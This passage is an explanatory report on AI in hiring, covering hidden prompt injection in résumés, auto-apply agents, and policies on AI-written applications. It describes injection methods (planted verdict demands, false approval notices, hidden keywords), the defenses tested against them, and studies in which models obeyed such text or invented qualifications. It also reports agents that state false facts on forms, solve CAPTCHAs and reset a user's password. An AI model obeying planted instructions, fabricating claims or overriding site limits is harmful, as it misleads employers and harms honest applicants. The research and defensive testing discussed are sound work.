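Other experiments tested more models and more kinds of hidden text. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, had models rate 150 pairings of real LinkedIn profiles and job postings as no match, potential match or strong match. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, hidden keywords moved 9% of candidates up at least one category. A direct instruction moved 18%, invented experience moved 27%, and false notices that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements moved 49%. Some of these candidates might have moved up anyway, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

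Applicants mostly hide keywords, which were the least effective method in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues suggest keywords may be popular because many hiring systems first extract skills and experience into separate fields, then match those fields against the job. These systems can count a hidden keyword but discard an instruction. Mu and colleagues didn't test such systems, because they gave the models the whole text.

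Hidden text also succeeded far more often when the model reasoned less before answering. It worked about 95% of the time when GPT-5 Mini reasoned as little as possible, compared with 17% to 26% at the high reasoning setting, depending on where in the résumé the text appeared. An employer that chooses the quickest and cheapest setting to screen thousands of résumés may therefore be choosing the one most vulnerable to hidden text.

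Roy and colleagues tested more recent models in their November 2026 audit. They planted three kinds of text in résumés: demands for a particular verdict, false claims that a manager had approved an exception, and suggestions that looser evidence would be acceptable. Three of the four models often complied when unprotected.

They then tried telling the model that the résumé was evidence, not a source of instructions, and replacing the spaces in the résumé with a special character so that the model could always recognize the applicant's words. At best, these protections cut compliance with the résumé's instructions from about 96% to below 6%. The warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying even when the text was marked.

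In all 93 cases where manipulation flipped the verdict as the manipulator wanted, the model's explanation also contained new errors. These cases include requests by unauthorized staff as well as text in résumés. For example, a model might record a missing qualification as met. A manager who reads only the explanation may see a consistent case for the wrong candidate, and would have to open the résumé to discover the problem.

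Evidence on consumer chatbots is mixed. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test in which one of twelve assistants obeyed a deliberately crude, easily recognized instruction hidden on a web page, and three warned the user. A better-disguised instruction might have fooled more of them. Search Engine Journal reports an experiment on research papers in which hidden text steered both ChatGPT and Gemini toward favorable judgments more than 98% of the time. Neither test involved hiring software, but an employer can't assume that a screener is safe just because it runs on a well-known model.

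### Keeping the applicant's words separate

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested two defenses on 104 short invented résumés, 72 of which contained planted instructions. Filtering removes hidden text, odd characters and phrases that sound like commands. Separation puts the applicant's text in a marked block, apart from the employer's instructions, and tells the screener never to follow anything inside it. All 72 attempts worked with no defense, 12 worked with filtering alone, and none worked with separation alone.

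The zero is weak evidence about real screeners because Barach used a simulated one, a program written to follow commands outside the marked block and ignore those inside it. Barach acknowledges that a real model would sometimes follow commands inside the block, and Nemotron-3-Ultra is an example.

Barach's detector missed four of the 72 attempts, and in all four the text was in plain sight. An applicant can reword an instruction to get past a filter that looks for commands, but hiding it leaves a clue that doesn't depend on the wording. Any human who reads the page can see an instruction that isn't hidden. Hidden text would never reach a screener that receives only what appears on the page. Barach's first version can't yet handle PDFs or word-processor files, the formats most applicants use. The detector that Zhang and colleagues built works on PDFs, and it cost about $20 to run on all of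 the nearly 200,000 résumés.

### When an employer finds it

Reactions to hidden text vary widely. Natalie Park, a recruiter for the e-commerce company Commercetools, told the New York Times that she finds it almost every week and rejects the applicants. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, called an applicant who had used it, and the conversation was "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh." He said some managers admire the inventiveness and others see deceit. The applicant, Tom Oliver, didn't get the job, but he saw nothing wrong with hiding text because "you just need that first chance."

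Courts may penalize hidden instructions to AI systems. Mintz describes a Brazilian case in which two lawyers used white text in a petition to instruct the court's AI system not to challenge it. The court found the text and fined them.

Automatic rejection can exclude innocent applicants, since about one flag in seven at hireEZ was a false alarm and some applicants may not know what their template contains. Mu and colleagues also tried telling the screener to reject anyone who seemed to be cheating. By their measure, this cut successful manipulation by 10.1% but raised wrongful rejections by 12.5%. Barach advises sending flagged files to a person along with the evidence. A phone call like Taylor's takes a few minutes and gives an innocent applicant the chance to explain.

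Some website owners plant text for AI as well. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a 2026 study of planted text on web pages, includes an example aimed at AI assistants that write job applications. The text contains an instruction to use a phrase that would reveal that an AI wrote the application, along with a request that human readers ignore it. This trap can show that nobody read the advertisement, but it doesn't make a weak applicant look strong.

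### Should an assistant add hidden text on request?

The graduate with six interviews got her hidden instructions from ChatGPT, which suggested several when she asked. This is one person's account from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how assistants respond today. The experiments above tested only whether models obey hidden text, not whether they would write it.

Hiding keywords is easiest to defend when they name skills the applicant really has and she fears that a filter will reject her for leaving one out. But a visible skills section would get her past the same filter without the risk that a recruiter like Park will reject her for hiding text. The need is also shrinking, since The Independent reports that screeners using language models are less likely than older systems to reject someone over a single word.

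An assistant should therefore decline to hide the list and offer to write the visible version. It can also check that software extracts the text correctly, since a résumé with columns or graphics may come out scrambled. Some invisible text is legitimate, such as a chart description that a blind reader's software reads aloud, because it gives that reader information everyone else can see.

False keywords are a lie whether or not anyone can see them, and hiding them makes the lie harder to catch. An applicant may well be right that the advertisement demands more than the job needs and that she could learn the program in a week. An assistant can help her make that case openly, by describing a similar program she has used or a course she has started.

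Applicants who want a hidden instruction can make a stronger argument than some people admit. The wording is widely shared on social media, so refusing to provide it barely slows them down. An employer could screen out hidden text for a fraction of a cent per résumé, and a human will normally interview the candidate before hiring. Fame Razak, a London consultant who tried it, told the New York Times, "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me," referring to recruiters' own use of AI.

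Razak's comparison would justify using AI to write a résumé that an employer will use AI to read, but not dictating the screener's verdict. A later interview can expose the weaker candidate, but it doesn't bring back the stronger one who never made the shortlist. Although applicants can already copy a line from a video, an assistant can write new wording for each application and adapt it to the kinds of instructions the screener is known to follow. An assistant that did this by default would offer it to millions of people at once.

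Refusing to add hidden text can also protect the applicant. Razak got five interviews, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding the text. An assistant can explain that risk without lecturing, then help with the applicant's actual goal of getting a person to read the application. It could describe the applicant's real experience in the advertisement's terms, draft a short message to the hiring manager or ask the employer for a human review. If it notices hidden text in a template the user downloaded, it should tell the user and offer to remove it.

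Security testing is the one case where writing a hidden instruction serves the employer. Mintz advises companies to test their screening tools regularly for manipulated results, which requires examples. If the hospital asks for test résumés to find out whether its screener follows planted text, it has agreed to the attempted manipulation, and no real applicant needs to lose a place. The test should use invented candidates and a copy of the system, kept separate from any live vacancy.

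Anyone can claim to be a tester, and an assistant usually can't verify it, but the details of the request help. A tester needs invented résumés and a record of the results, while someone who wants the text in their own résumé before Friday's deadline is probably applying for a job. When the assistant can't tell, it can offer a test that wouldn't help anyone get an interview, such as a planted line asking the screener to add an unusual word to its report. If the word appears, the employer knows that the system follows applicants' instructions.

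## Tools that apply automatically, and their duties to employers

Auto-apply agents submit applications for the applicant, whereas an applicant who gets hidden text from an assistant still has to submit the application herself. The résumé-software company Jobscan defines these agents by that step. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a browser extension from the company Simplify that tailors the résumé and fills in job forms with one click but doesn't submit them, while other tools do. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software firm Greenhouse, says applicants can buy a tool for about $20 that applies to every job on his platform (Royle, 2026, *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad*).

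### From search to submission

Suppose the data analyst gives an agent her résumé, her preferences and access to her account on a job site. The agent searches for openings and compares each one with her profile. A strict matching rule might leave ten jobs a week, and a loose one several hundred. For each remaining job, the agent tailors her résumé to the advertisement and writes a cover letter.

Then it reaches the employer's form, which may ask whether she can legally work in the country, how long she has used a certain database and what salary she expects. If her profile contains the answer, the agent copies it. If not, the agent has to stop and ask her, or guess. Many forms end with a box confirming that everything above is true, which the agent ticks before submitting the form.

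In 2024 a reporter watched a free agent called AI Hawk apply for jobs on LinkedIn during breakfast. According to 404 Media's *‘I Applied to 2,843 Roles’*, the agent chose a job, entered his details, produced a résumé and letter, and stated that he was authorized to work. It applied for 17 jobs in an hour. In a summary of the article, forum reader Please_Do_Not adds that the agent told some employers he lived in Italy, not the United States, where he actually lived, and put the wrong company's name in a letter.

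Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but Careery, which compares these tools, warns that one wrong answer about visa sponsorship can end an application.

### How many applications arrive

The best figures on volume come from companies that make the software employers use to receive applications. Perry (2026), in *Recruiter Productivity*, analyzed 109 million applications handled by one of them, Ashby. Employers received 121 applications per hire in early 2021, 319 at the peak in late 2024 and 291 in early 2026. The share of applications that led to an interview fell from 7% or 8% in 2021 to about 4%.

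Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) covers 161.8 million American applications from January to August 2026. Of every 1,000 applications, 32 led to a first interview and 5 to a hire. Gem's *Benchmarks Report 2026* (2026), from another recruiting platform, also found that employers hired 0.5% of applicants.

None of these records shows how many applications came from agents. Applications per hire also rises when employers hire fewer people, even if nobody applies more often. At Greenhouse the figure fell from 249 in January to 199 in August while the number of applications stayed flat, because employers were hiring more. The job market probably explains part of the earlier rise too. American job openings fell from about 11.3 million in 2022 to 7.2 million in 2025, according to government figures cited by Jobscan. If the number of applications had stayed the same, that drop would have raised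 applications per opening by more than half.

The timing also suggests several causes. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Ashby's *EMEA Recruiter Productivity* found the sharpest rise in applications between 2022 and 2023, before 404 Media reported on the spread of application bots. AI tools may well have added a great many applications since then, but neither Ashby's nor Greenhouse's latest figures show that the volume is still rising.

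Similar caution applies to some of the more dramatic numbers. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) gives Greenhouse's figure that applications per recruiter have risen 412%, but doesn't say since when. Gem puts the rise at 93% since 2021, and its customers' recruiting teams have shrunk by 14%, so each recruiter would have more to read even if applicants had not changed their behavior. Averages also hide large differences between employers. Chait told Fortune that a famous company can get tens of thousands of applications for a job while a similar but less well-known one gets very few.

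### One vacancy at The Markup

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covers technology, received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising for an engineer. In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky (2026) describes reading them all. The same phone numbers and email addresses appeared under different names. Many applicants explained why they wanted the job in the same four sentences, which summarized parts of the newsroom's "About" page and the advertisement in turn. The Markup had not prohibited AI help.

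Some of the experience matched the advertisement suspiciously well. One applicant said a job at a trucking company had involved working closely with journalists on data dashboards. Another claimed to have built The Markup's own website.

Losowsky interviewed one doubtful candidate because a professional contact confirmed the man's employment and recommended him highly. On the video call, the candidate said it was freezing in his North Carolina town, where the temperature that day was 82 degrees Fahrenheit. Losowsky later sent a screenshot to the contact, who replied that this was not the man his company had employed.

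After less than a day, Losowsky removed the advertisement from three large job boards and used the newsroom's own outreach to find applicants. Few suspicious applications arrived after that, and The Markup hired from a strong shortlist. But honest engineers who relied on those boards lost their chance to see the job.

Auto-apply agents may not have sent most of these applications. Shared phone numbers and a stand-in at an interview suggest organized fraud. The résumé from the trucking company is harder to interpret, because a real employee could have failed to notice that a tool had invented the work with journalists.

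### Real people rejected as fakes

Employers who have been through something like this become suspicious, and forecasts make them more so. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) reports the research firm Gartner's estimate that about one in four job applicants could be fictitious by 2028.

In a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 90% believed they had turned away real candidates because they suspected the applications were fake or AI-generated, and 34% said this happened often (Human Resources Director, *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge*, 2026). Among the British and Irish respondents, 89% believed they had done so (Kitson, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, 2026).

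These numbers are much weaker evidence than the platform records are. A manager who remembers making one mistake counts toward the 90% as much as a manager who makes one every week, and few managers learn that someone they rejected was genuine. Greenhouse also sells AI interviews, which it recommends as the solution.

Still, the managers are probably right that they reject some real applicants as fake. Recruiters in Abbas Nejad and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell which letters involved ChatGPT, and even a fairly good filter would reject many real people. Suppose 100 of 400 applications are fake, and a recruiter catches 80 of them but wrongly suspects 10% of the genuine ones. The recruiter rejects 30 real applicants, more than a quarter of everyone rejected as fake.

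Orosz (2026), in *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, reports that some technology recruiters have given up on unsolicited applications, while experienced engineers feel ignored. Employers as a whole still hire from them. In Perry's data, unsolicited applications led to 52% of hires in early 2026, up from 38% in early 2021.

### How often AI invents experience

In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) measured how often a tool that improves résumés adds things the candidate never said. Takano used ten invented résumés, each with a list of what the candidate had done and a list of plausible things the candidate had not. Each résumé was paired with two job advertisements, one close to the candidate's experience and one more of a stretch. Every advertisement included, as bait, one requirement the candidate didn't meet.

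Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each résumé for each advertisement three times under each of three conditions. The first condition used an ordinary request to improve the résumé. The second used a request that also prohibited unsupported additions and exaggeration. The third used the ordinary request, and Takano then corrected the result against the lists. A Google model counted the errors, which included inventing a skill and dropping a limiting word such as "basic".

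With the ordinary request and no review, 58 of the 60 résumés (96.7%) contained at least one unsupported claim. The average was 6.8 unsupported claims per résumé. The table shows the results for the reviewed set before and after Takano's corrections, and for the other conditions.

| Version | Résumés with an unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per résumé | Claimed to meet the bait requirement |
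|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, before human review | 96.7% | 6.88 | 47% |
| Ordinary request, after human review | 75.0% | 2.82 | 2% |
| Request with written prohibition | 50.0% | 0.92 | 5% |
| Newer model, ordinary request | 90.0% | 4.65 | 11% |

The written prohibition seems to work better than the human reviewer, but the gap between 50% and 75% could be due to chance, and the two methods worked best on different errors. Takano removed every invented name and nearly every false claim of meeting the bait requirement, but only about 55% of the other new claims. The prohibition worked better against those other claims. Nobody has tested the two methods together.

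Takano concludes from the last row, which used Claude Fable 5, that better models alone don't solve the problem. The share of résumés with any error supports that conclusion, but the newer model took the bait far less often. Takano had it produce only 20 résumés and didn't test it with the prohibition.

People who change careers may be most at risk. Four of the résumés combined two fields, and the model altered roles and responsibilities more often when the fields were further apart. It made 12 such changes across a dozen versions of a résumé combining design and web programming, but 36 for one combining German legal practice and localization (adapting products for other countries). This is only weak evidence, because there was just one résumé at each distance, but it suggests that a nurse applying for the analyst's job should check her rewritten résumé especially carefully.

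The experiment has other limits. Its only reviewer was Takano, who also designed the study. A real applicant would know her own history better but might be less willing to delete a flattering mistake. The model invented names in 6 of the 60 unreviewed résumés, mainly because Takano had left names out to protect privacy. A claim missing from someone's résumé may still be true, as with the nurse's infection audit, so a tool can ask the applicant about it before adding it.

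The résumés rewritten with no prohibition also scored slightly higher for fitting the advertisement, 4.88 out of 5 against 4.55, partly because they contained invented qualifications. A company that tunes its agent for the best match could therefore make it fabricate more without intending to.

### Who makes the claim

If an assistant drafts a résumé that lists a certificate the applicant doesn't have, she can delete the entry before the employer sees it. If she leaves it in and sends the résumé, she is responsible for the claim. An agent that submits the same résumé makes the claim to the employer before any person has read it. Developers' honesty rules treat a drafted letter as the user's speech, but it is harder to apply that reasoning to an answer that the agent chose and the user never saw.

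The agent still works for the applicant. It can make the best case for her and leave out a short job that went badly. Its duties to the employer are more limited, and the first is to tell the truth.

### Truth and the applicant's review

An employer relies on the answers in an application form because it can't yet learn most of them any other way. An agent can take an applicant's side without making false statements for her, just as a lawyer can for a client. The applicant may still feel that it should give whatever answer gets her past the filter, especially if the filter is a bad one. But an agent that fills in hundreds of forms is badly placed to decide which requirements to ignore, because some are absurd and others, such as a nursing license, are not. It should ask the applicant about any doubtful question and answer the rest from facts she has confirmed.

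Truthfulness usually serves the applicant's interests too. An interviewer may start by asking about a certificate the tool invented, and she might not even know that her résumé mentions it.

The applicant usually has to tick a box at the end of the form to confirm her answers, and she can't honestly do that if she hasn't seen them. Reading every application may defeat the purpose of having an agent, but she has less reason to skip it than the people who often sign tax returns they have barely read because they trust their accountant. An accountant prepares one return from one set of records, while the agent writes a new account of her career for every employer. If Takano's results carried over to real applications, about half of those accounts would contain something unsupported, even with a written instruction forbidding unsupported claims.

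Some agents apply too quickly for users to properly review each application. The title of *Claude Haiku Reset My LinkedIn Password Mid-Application* (2026), from a site that lists AI tools, credits the open-source agent ApplyPilot with 1,000 applications in two days. Even without sleeping, a user would have less than three minutes to check each one.

A better design would let the analyst approve her standard answers once and then show her only the new sentences, each beside the fact that supports it. EZCollegeApp, the tool presented in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications*, does something similar for students by giving a source for each suggestion and leaving the final wording and submission to them. Some commercial services have their own staff check applications instead. The staff can catch a wrong company name, but they can't know whether the analyst has used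 a database for two years or four.

### Fit and interest

A hiring manager at a Swiss startup told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, that one position drew 600 applications in two days. The company immediately rejected about 300 of them because it didn't sponsor visas. It turned down another 30% for reasons such as poor spoken English or no desire to move to Switzerland. An agent could have checked for a visa problem in seconds, before the company had to deal with the application. An agent should therefore apply only for jobs the applicant could plausibly get and would want.

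Applicants have good reasons to apply for many jobs, though. Many advertised jobs are not really open. In the New Zealand survey that Edmunds reported, a quarter of people had applied for a job that was already filled. In another Greenhouse survey, covered by HR Dive, 49% of American job seekers said they applied to more positions just to get past automated filters. An agent that applied less often than its user wanted might seem to be working for the employer.

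The duty should leave room for applicants who fall slightly short of the listed requirements, because employers often list preferences as requirements. An analyst with four years' experience can reasonably apply for a job that asks for five. But if she lacks a work permit and the company won't sponsor one, nothing she writes can change the result. To check her interest, the agent could show her a dozen openings and ask which interviews she would attend. Fortune (2025) repeats a complaint about people who used AI to apply so widely that they arrived at interviews unsure what the company did.

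It isn't clear that applying indiscriminately works. By the forum reader's account, the man who applied for 2,843 jobs got four interviews, or about one for every 700 applications. The average at Greenhouse is one for every 31. Entrepreneur reports that another user claimed about 50 interviews in a month. These are two anecdotes, and nobody has compared the applicants' qualifications, so they are weak evidence. The job-search company Adzuna says its agent sends only targeted applications, which would avoid the worst waste if true.

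### Site rules and limits

Job sites may prohibit automated applications or cap their number, and applicants accept those terms when they join. Semafor reported in 2024 that people were using bots on LinkedIn despite the company's efforts to block them. *Claude Haiku Reset My LinkedIn Password Mid-Application* says that ApplyPilot controls an ordinary browser, which makes it hard to detect, and can use a paid service to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to check that a visitor is human.

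LinkedIn's rules also protect its business. The company supplies AI to recruiters and sells job seekers a premium membership for $29.99 a month, so applicants may wonder why it blocks their own software. The analyst might say that if the account is hers, she can decide whether to risk losing it.

She can accept that risk for herself, but a limit on applications also protects people who keep to it. If everyone else on a site can send six a month and her agent opens extra accounts to send 60, she gains at their expense. Solving a CAPTCHA for her also comes close to lying, since the puzzle is meant to check that a person is there. If a ban on automation seems unreasonable, for instance to someone who finds typing painful, the agent can prepare the answers for her to submit, provided the site allows that. Before she relies on the agent, it should also explain the risk to her account. According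 to the article's title, one user's agent reset his LinkedIn password during an application.

### Saying that it is an agent

After receiving an application, a recruiter may write to ask about a date or other detail. If an agent replies in the analyst's name, the recruiter will probably think the analyst is attentive and interested, when she may not have seen the message. So if the recruiter asks whether a person is replying, the agent should say that it is software acting for the analyst.

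The analyst could lose the interview if her agent answers truthfully. Many recruiters say they already reject real people over suspected AI use, and an applicant might fairly ask why her own agent should give them a reason to reject her. This is a serious objection, and it supports keeping the duty narrow. The agent doesn't have to announce itself on every form, and it can pass the recruiter's question to the analyst to answer herself. But it shouldn't deny being an AI. If agents routinely did, recruiters would learn nothing by asking and would go back to judging by style, which also leads them to reject people who wrote every word themselves.

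Employers can make it less risky to answer honestly about automation by stating in the advertisement which kinds they accept. They owe applicants the same honesty, so a candidate who asks whether the interviewer is a person should get a true answer. Kitson reports that 41% of the British and Irish employers surveyed already use AI interviews.

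## Authorship of writing samples and take-home assessments

Evaluators assume that applicants wrote the essays, code and test answers submitted in their names, just as a recruiter assumes that an analyst wrote a reply sent in her name. Which parts of the work applicants are assumed to have done themselves depends on what the evaluator wants to learn from it.

### What a submission implies

Suppose the hospital manager asks the data analyst for a cover letter and a take-home test that gives her two hours to find planted errors in a spreadsheet of ward admissions and calculate average waiting times. The letter mostly reports evidence about her that exists elsewhere. If a friend writes it, the manager can still phone a former employer to confirm the experience it describes, though the letter no longer shows how much she wants the job. The test is itself the evidence of her skill, so if the friend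 does it, every answer may be right, but the manager learns only that the friend can analyze data.

In *Written work*, the University of Oxford tells graduate applicants that a writing sample must be entirely their own. It also advises them not to send co-authored work, even with every author listed, because assessors will struggle to judge what the applicant contributed. Listing every author is honest, so this advice is about how useful the sample is as evidence.

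Whether ghostwriting deceives depends on what the audience expects. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's text doesn't deceive her listeners, who want to know what the government will do and assume that ministers have speechwriters. But if she sent the same speech to Oxford as a sample of her prose, she would be falsely claiming to have written it. Employers accept professionally edited résumés for much the same reason that voters accept speechwriters.

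An evaluator's private expectation isn't enough to determine whether using AI is acceptable, because applicants can't know that a manager dislikes AI if the manager never mentions it. A fairer standard is what an applicant could reasonably infer the evaluator is relying on. For a timed test of data analysis, that is the applicant's own skill at analyzing data, whether or not there is a written rule about AI.

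Evaluators who expect candidates to use AI aren't deceived by it, but they still lose evidence of the candidates' ability. A manager who assumes that a chatbot did every candidate's test can't tell from the tests who would be good at the job.

### The same certificate, read differently

Common App, which runs the application form shared by many American colleges, has applicants certify that everything they submit is "my own work, factually true, and honestly presented." A student who certifies this falsely can lose their place or, later, their degree. Brown University's *Integrity in the Application Process* reproduces Common App's definition of fraud, which includes intentionally presenting the "substantive content or output" of an AI system as one's own original work. That leaves room for using AI to correct spelling, but it is unclear whether an AI-generated outline counts as substantive.

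Colleges have set different rules for using AI in application essays. Brown allows it only for spelling and grammar. Notre Dame warns that applicants who submit content AI has "generated, drafted, or substantially written" may lose their offer of admission. The University of Pennsylvania is more permissive. Its *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process* applies the same standard to help from a counselor, a thesaurus or an AI tool, and lets applicants use AI to organize their thoughts. An applicant could therefore ask an AI assistant to put her notes in order for Penn but not for Brown. If she sends both colleges the same essay, she has to follow Brown's rule.

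Penn also says an essay isn't ready if the applicant couldn't explain in conversation how she arrived at it. This test would catch someone who submitted a chatbot's essay unread. It works less well for an applicant who adopted the chatbot's idea that the shop taught her resilience, came to believe it, and can now discuss it fluently. She would pass because she understands the essay, and she would have to admit where the idea came from only if someone asked.

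British applicants make a more explicit declaration. They must declare that their personal statement hasn't been copied or provided from another source, including AI software, according to *A guide to using AI and ChatGPT with your personal statement* from UCAS, the country's central admissions service. UCAS says that universities could treat using AI to generate "all or a large part" of a statement as cheating. But it encourages applicants to use AI for ideas, structure and readability, and mentions that Microsoft Copilot can turn a few bullet points into the first draft of a paragraph. An applicant who kept that paragraph would have trouble making the declaration. The University of Hull's *Can I use AI to write my personal statement?* gives a simpler rule, to use AI "as a helper – not a ghost-writer."

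Some universities set different rules for different documents. The University of Cambridge bans AI from postgraduate personal statements and CVs, even for help with English, but permits it in research proposals if applicants acknowledge the content it generated. The stricter rule for personal statements fits their purpose, which is to show who the applicant is rather than to set out a plan. The ban on CVs is harder to explain, since a CV mostly reports facts that Cambridge can check.

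Cardiff University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Admissions Process* allows AI help with a CV but not the creation of a portfolio, which is the evidence of what an artist or designer can do. Cardiff may also use an international applicant's personal statement to judge whether they really intend to study. If it doubts this, it may refuse to issue the document needed for a student visa. Applicants who think of the statement as a formality could easily miss this use of it.

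### What research funders mean by an author

British research funders mostly ask what AI contributed to the thinking. UKRI, the main public funder, distinguishes minimal from substantive use in its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. Translating an entire application into English is minimal, and applicants need not mention it. Generating a short abstract or helping to develop a hypothesis is substantive, and UKRI expects applicants to be open about it. Wellcome, a charitable foundation, makes disclosure compulsory in its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*. Both belong to the Research Funders Policy Group, whose *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, prohibits generating a whole application, or a section of one, "without human involvement". Read literally, this rule would allow a researcher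 to submit a machine-written section after changing one sentence.

NIH is stricter: its originality rule disqualifies an application if AI substantially developed even one section. In guidance from May 2026, NIH (2026) also asks researchers to describe clearly how they used AI, and warns that copying substantial text from an AI tool without disclosure could be plagiarism. A researcher who had an AI assistant draft the methods section therefore faces an awkward choice, because disclosing this could disqualify the application.

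The European Research Council treats help from AI and help from other people alike, leaving the applicant with "full and sole authorship responsibilities" (ERC, 2023; updated March 2026). Its president, Maria Leptin, called a ban "unpoliceable" in Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation*. The Australian Research Council likewise considers applicants to have authored whatever they submit, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*.

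In these rules, "author" can mean the person who produced the work or the person who takes responsibility for it. The second meaning may be enough for a grant proposal, because reviewers are judging a plan and someone has to carry it out honestly. It is not enough for the analyst's test, because she can take full responsibility for a friend's answers without being able to produce any of them. The Lister Institute, another British funder, covers both problems by telling applicants not to use AI in ways that "misrepresent authorship or inflate capability".

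| Rule | Correcting language | Ideas and structure | Writing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown University, essays | Spelling and grammar only | No | No |
| Penn, essays | Yes | Organizing thoughts | No |
| UCAS, personal statements | Yes | Yes | Could be cheating if a large part |
| University of Cambridge, postgraduate statements | No | No | No |
| Wellcome, grants | Yes, undeclared | Yes, if declared | Yes, if declared and a human takes part |
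| NIH, grants | Yes, within other policies | Limited help | No, if AI substantially develops a section |

### Employers that forbid, permit or require AI

Anthropic has held more than one position on applicants' use of AI. In February 2025, 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* reported that Anthropic made applicants agree not to use AI assistants when applying. The company also asked each applicant to answer "Why Anthropic?" in 200 to 400 words. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company wanted signs of genuine interest and of what candidates value.

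By July the company had replaced the ban with rules for each stage. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* tells applicants to write their own first draft and then refine it with Claude. They may use Claude to prepare for interviews, but not during a live interview or a take-home assessment unless Anthropic allows it. The guidance encourages a candidate who led a software migration to ask Claude for ways to quantify the result, but forbids candidates from having Claude write answers about experience they don't have. The company can't see who wrote the first draft, so it has to trust applicants to follow that rule.

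Other employers have similar rules. Two Chairs' *AI Usage Policy for Hiring*, last updated in August 2026, lets applicants use AI to improve a résumé's wording but bans AI in live interviews.

The design company Canva now expects many engineering candidates to use AI tools in technical interviews, since its engineers use them at work. It told Startup Daily that applicants had increasingly been using AI already, sometimes with tools designed to avoid detection. Meta gave a similar reason for developing interviews with an AI assistant. According to an internal post quoted in TechRadar's *Meta says it will let candidates use AI in some job interviews*, the format makes cheating with language models "less effective". In such an interview, the candidate's code is evidence only that she directed the tool well. If an employer requires AI, a candidate who quietly writes everything by hand hasn't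 shown the skill the employer asked to see.

### A test that allowed AI and still stopped working

Anthropic generally bans AI in take-home assessments, but it has made an exception since early 2024 for a test given to engineers who make software run faster on AI chips. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes the test. Candidates got a simulated chip and a slow program, had four hours to speed up the program, and could use any AI tools they liked. About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half. It helped Anthropic hire most of the team, including several strong engineers straight out of college with little on their résumés.

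By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat nearly all the humans within the time limit. Tristan Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test there, which he also shortened to two hours. This version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour and matched the best human result in two hours. The person who achieved that result had relied heavily on Claude 4.

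Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume rejected this because a ban would be hard to enforce and because engineers use AI on the job. He thought people should be able to distinguish themselves with it. Others proposed passing only candidates who clearly beat what Claude could do alone. He worried that candidates spend half of a two-hour test understanding the problem and might end up watching Claude work.

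Hume based his next attempt on a difficult problem he had once solved at Anthropic, but Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. He then built puzzles that use a tiny, unusual instruction set, inspired by a series of programming games. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried, and colleagues could still beat the model. Hume reports that early scores fit the quality of candidates' past work, though he gives no figures and regrets that the puzzles no longer resemble the job. Models stronger than Opus 4.5 may solve them.

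None of these candidates broke a rule or hid anything by using Claude. The test failed because Claude could do the task as well as the best candidates. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* reports that another Anthropic manager, Felix Rieseberg, dropped coding interviews for his team in October 2026 for a similar reason. The company's rules for other applicants didn't change.

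### Undisclosed use and wrongful suspicion

Isley and colleagues' study of a master's program showed that many applicants use AI even after signing a statement that they haven't. Comparable counts for take-home tests are hard to find. In an October 2026 ZipRecruiter survey cited by TechSpot, around 70% of employers said they had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out. This reflects employers' worry about AI but doesn't measure how many candidates cheat.

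Evaluators overrate their ability to spot AI. In a 2024 survey by the résumé company CV Genius, reported by Fortune (2025), about 74% of hiring managers said they could tell when an application involved AI. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues tested recruiters on this, they did no better than chance.

Detection software is more accurate on average, but its errors can fall disproportionately on particular groups. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half as AI-written, but they made few such errors on essays by American schoolchildren. Isley and colleagues found no such bias in a newer detector, but admissions officers' suspicions may be harder to correct than software.

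A rule against AI makes these mistakes more serious. An admissions officer may give a bland essay a lower mark, but may withdraw an offer after deciding that the essay breaks the certification. Brown checks a small random sample of incoming students each year by asking their school counselors to confirm a few facts. Random selection avoids singling out people whose prose sounds mechanical, but a counselor usually can't confirm who wrote an essay. For the analyst's test, the fairest check is for the manager to talk with her, ask her to explain one of her steps, then alter the question and see how she changes that step. The manager should still allow for nerves.

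### Why applicants stay silent

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report thirteen experiments in which people had less trust in professors, analysts and others who disclosed using AI. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people judged colleagues who used AI to be less competent and less motivated, and that these judgments affected how they assessed job candidates.

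These two findings give applicants a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose disclosure lowers a candidate's chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, and getting caught lowers it by 40. If she cares only about the job, silence is the better choice when the risk of getting caught is below 25%, and at most employers it is probably well below that.

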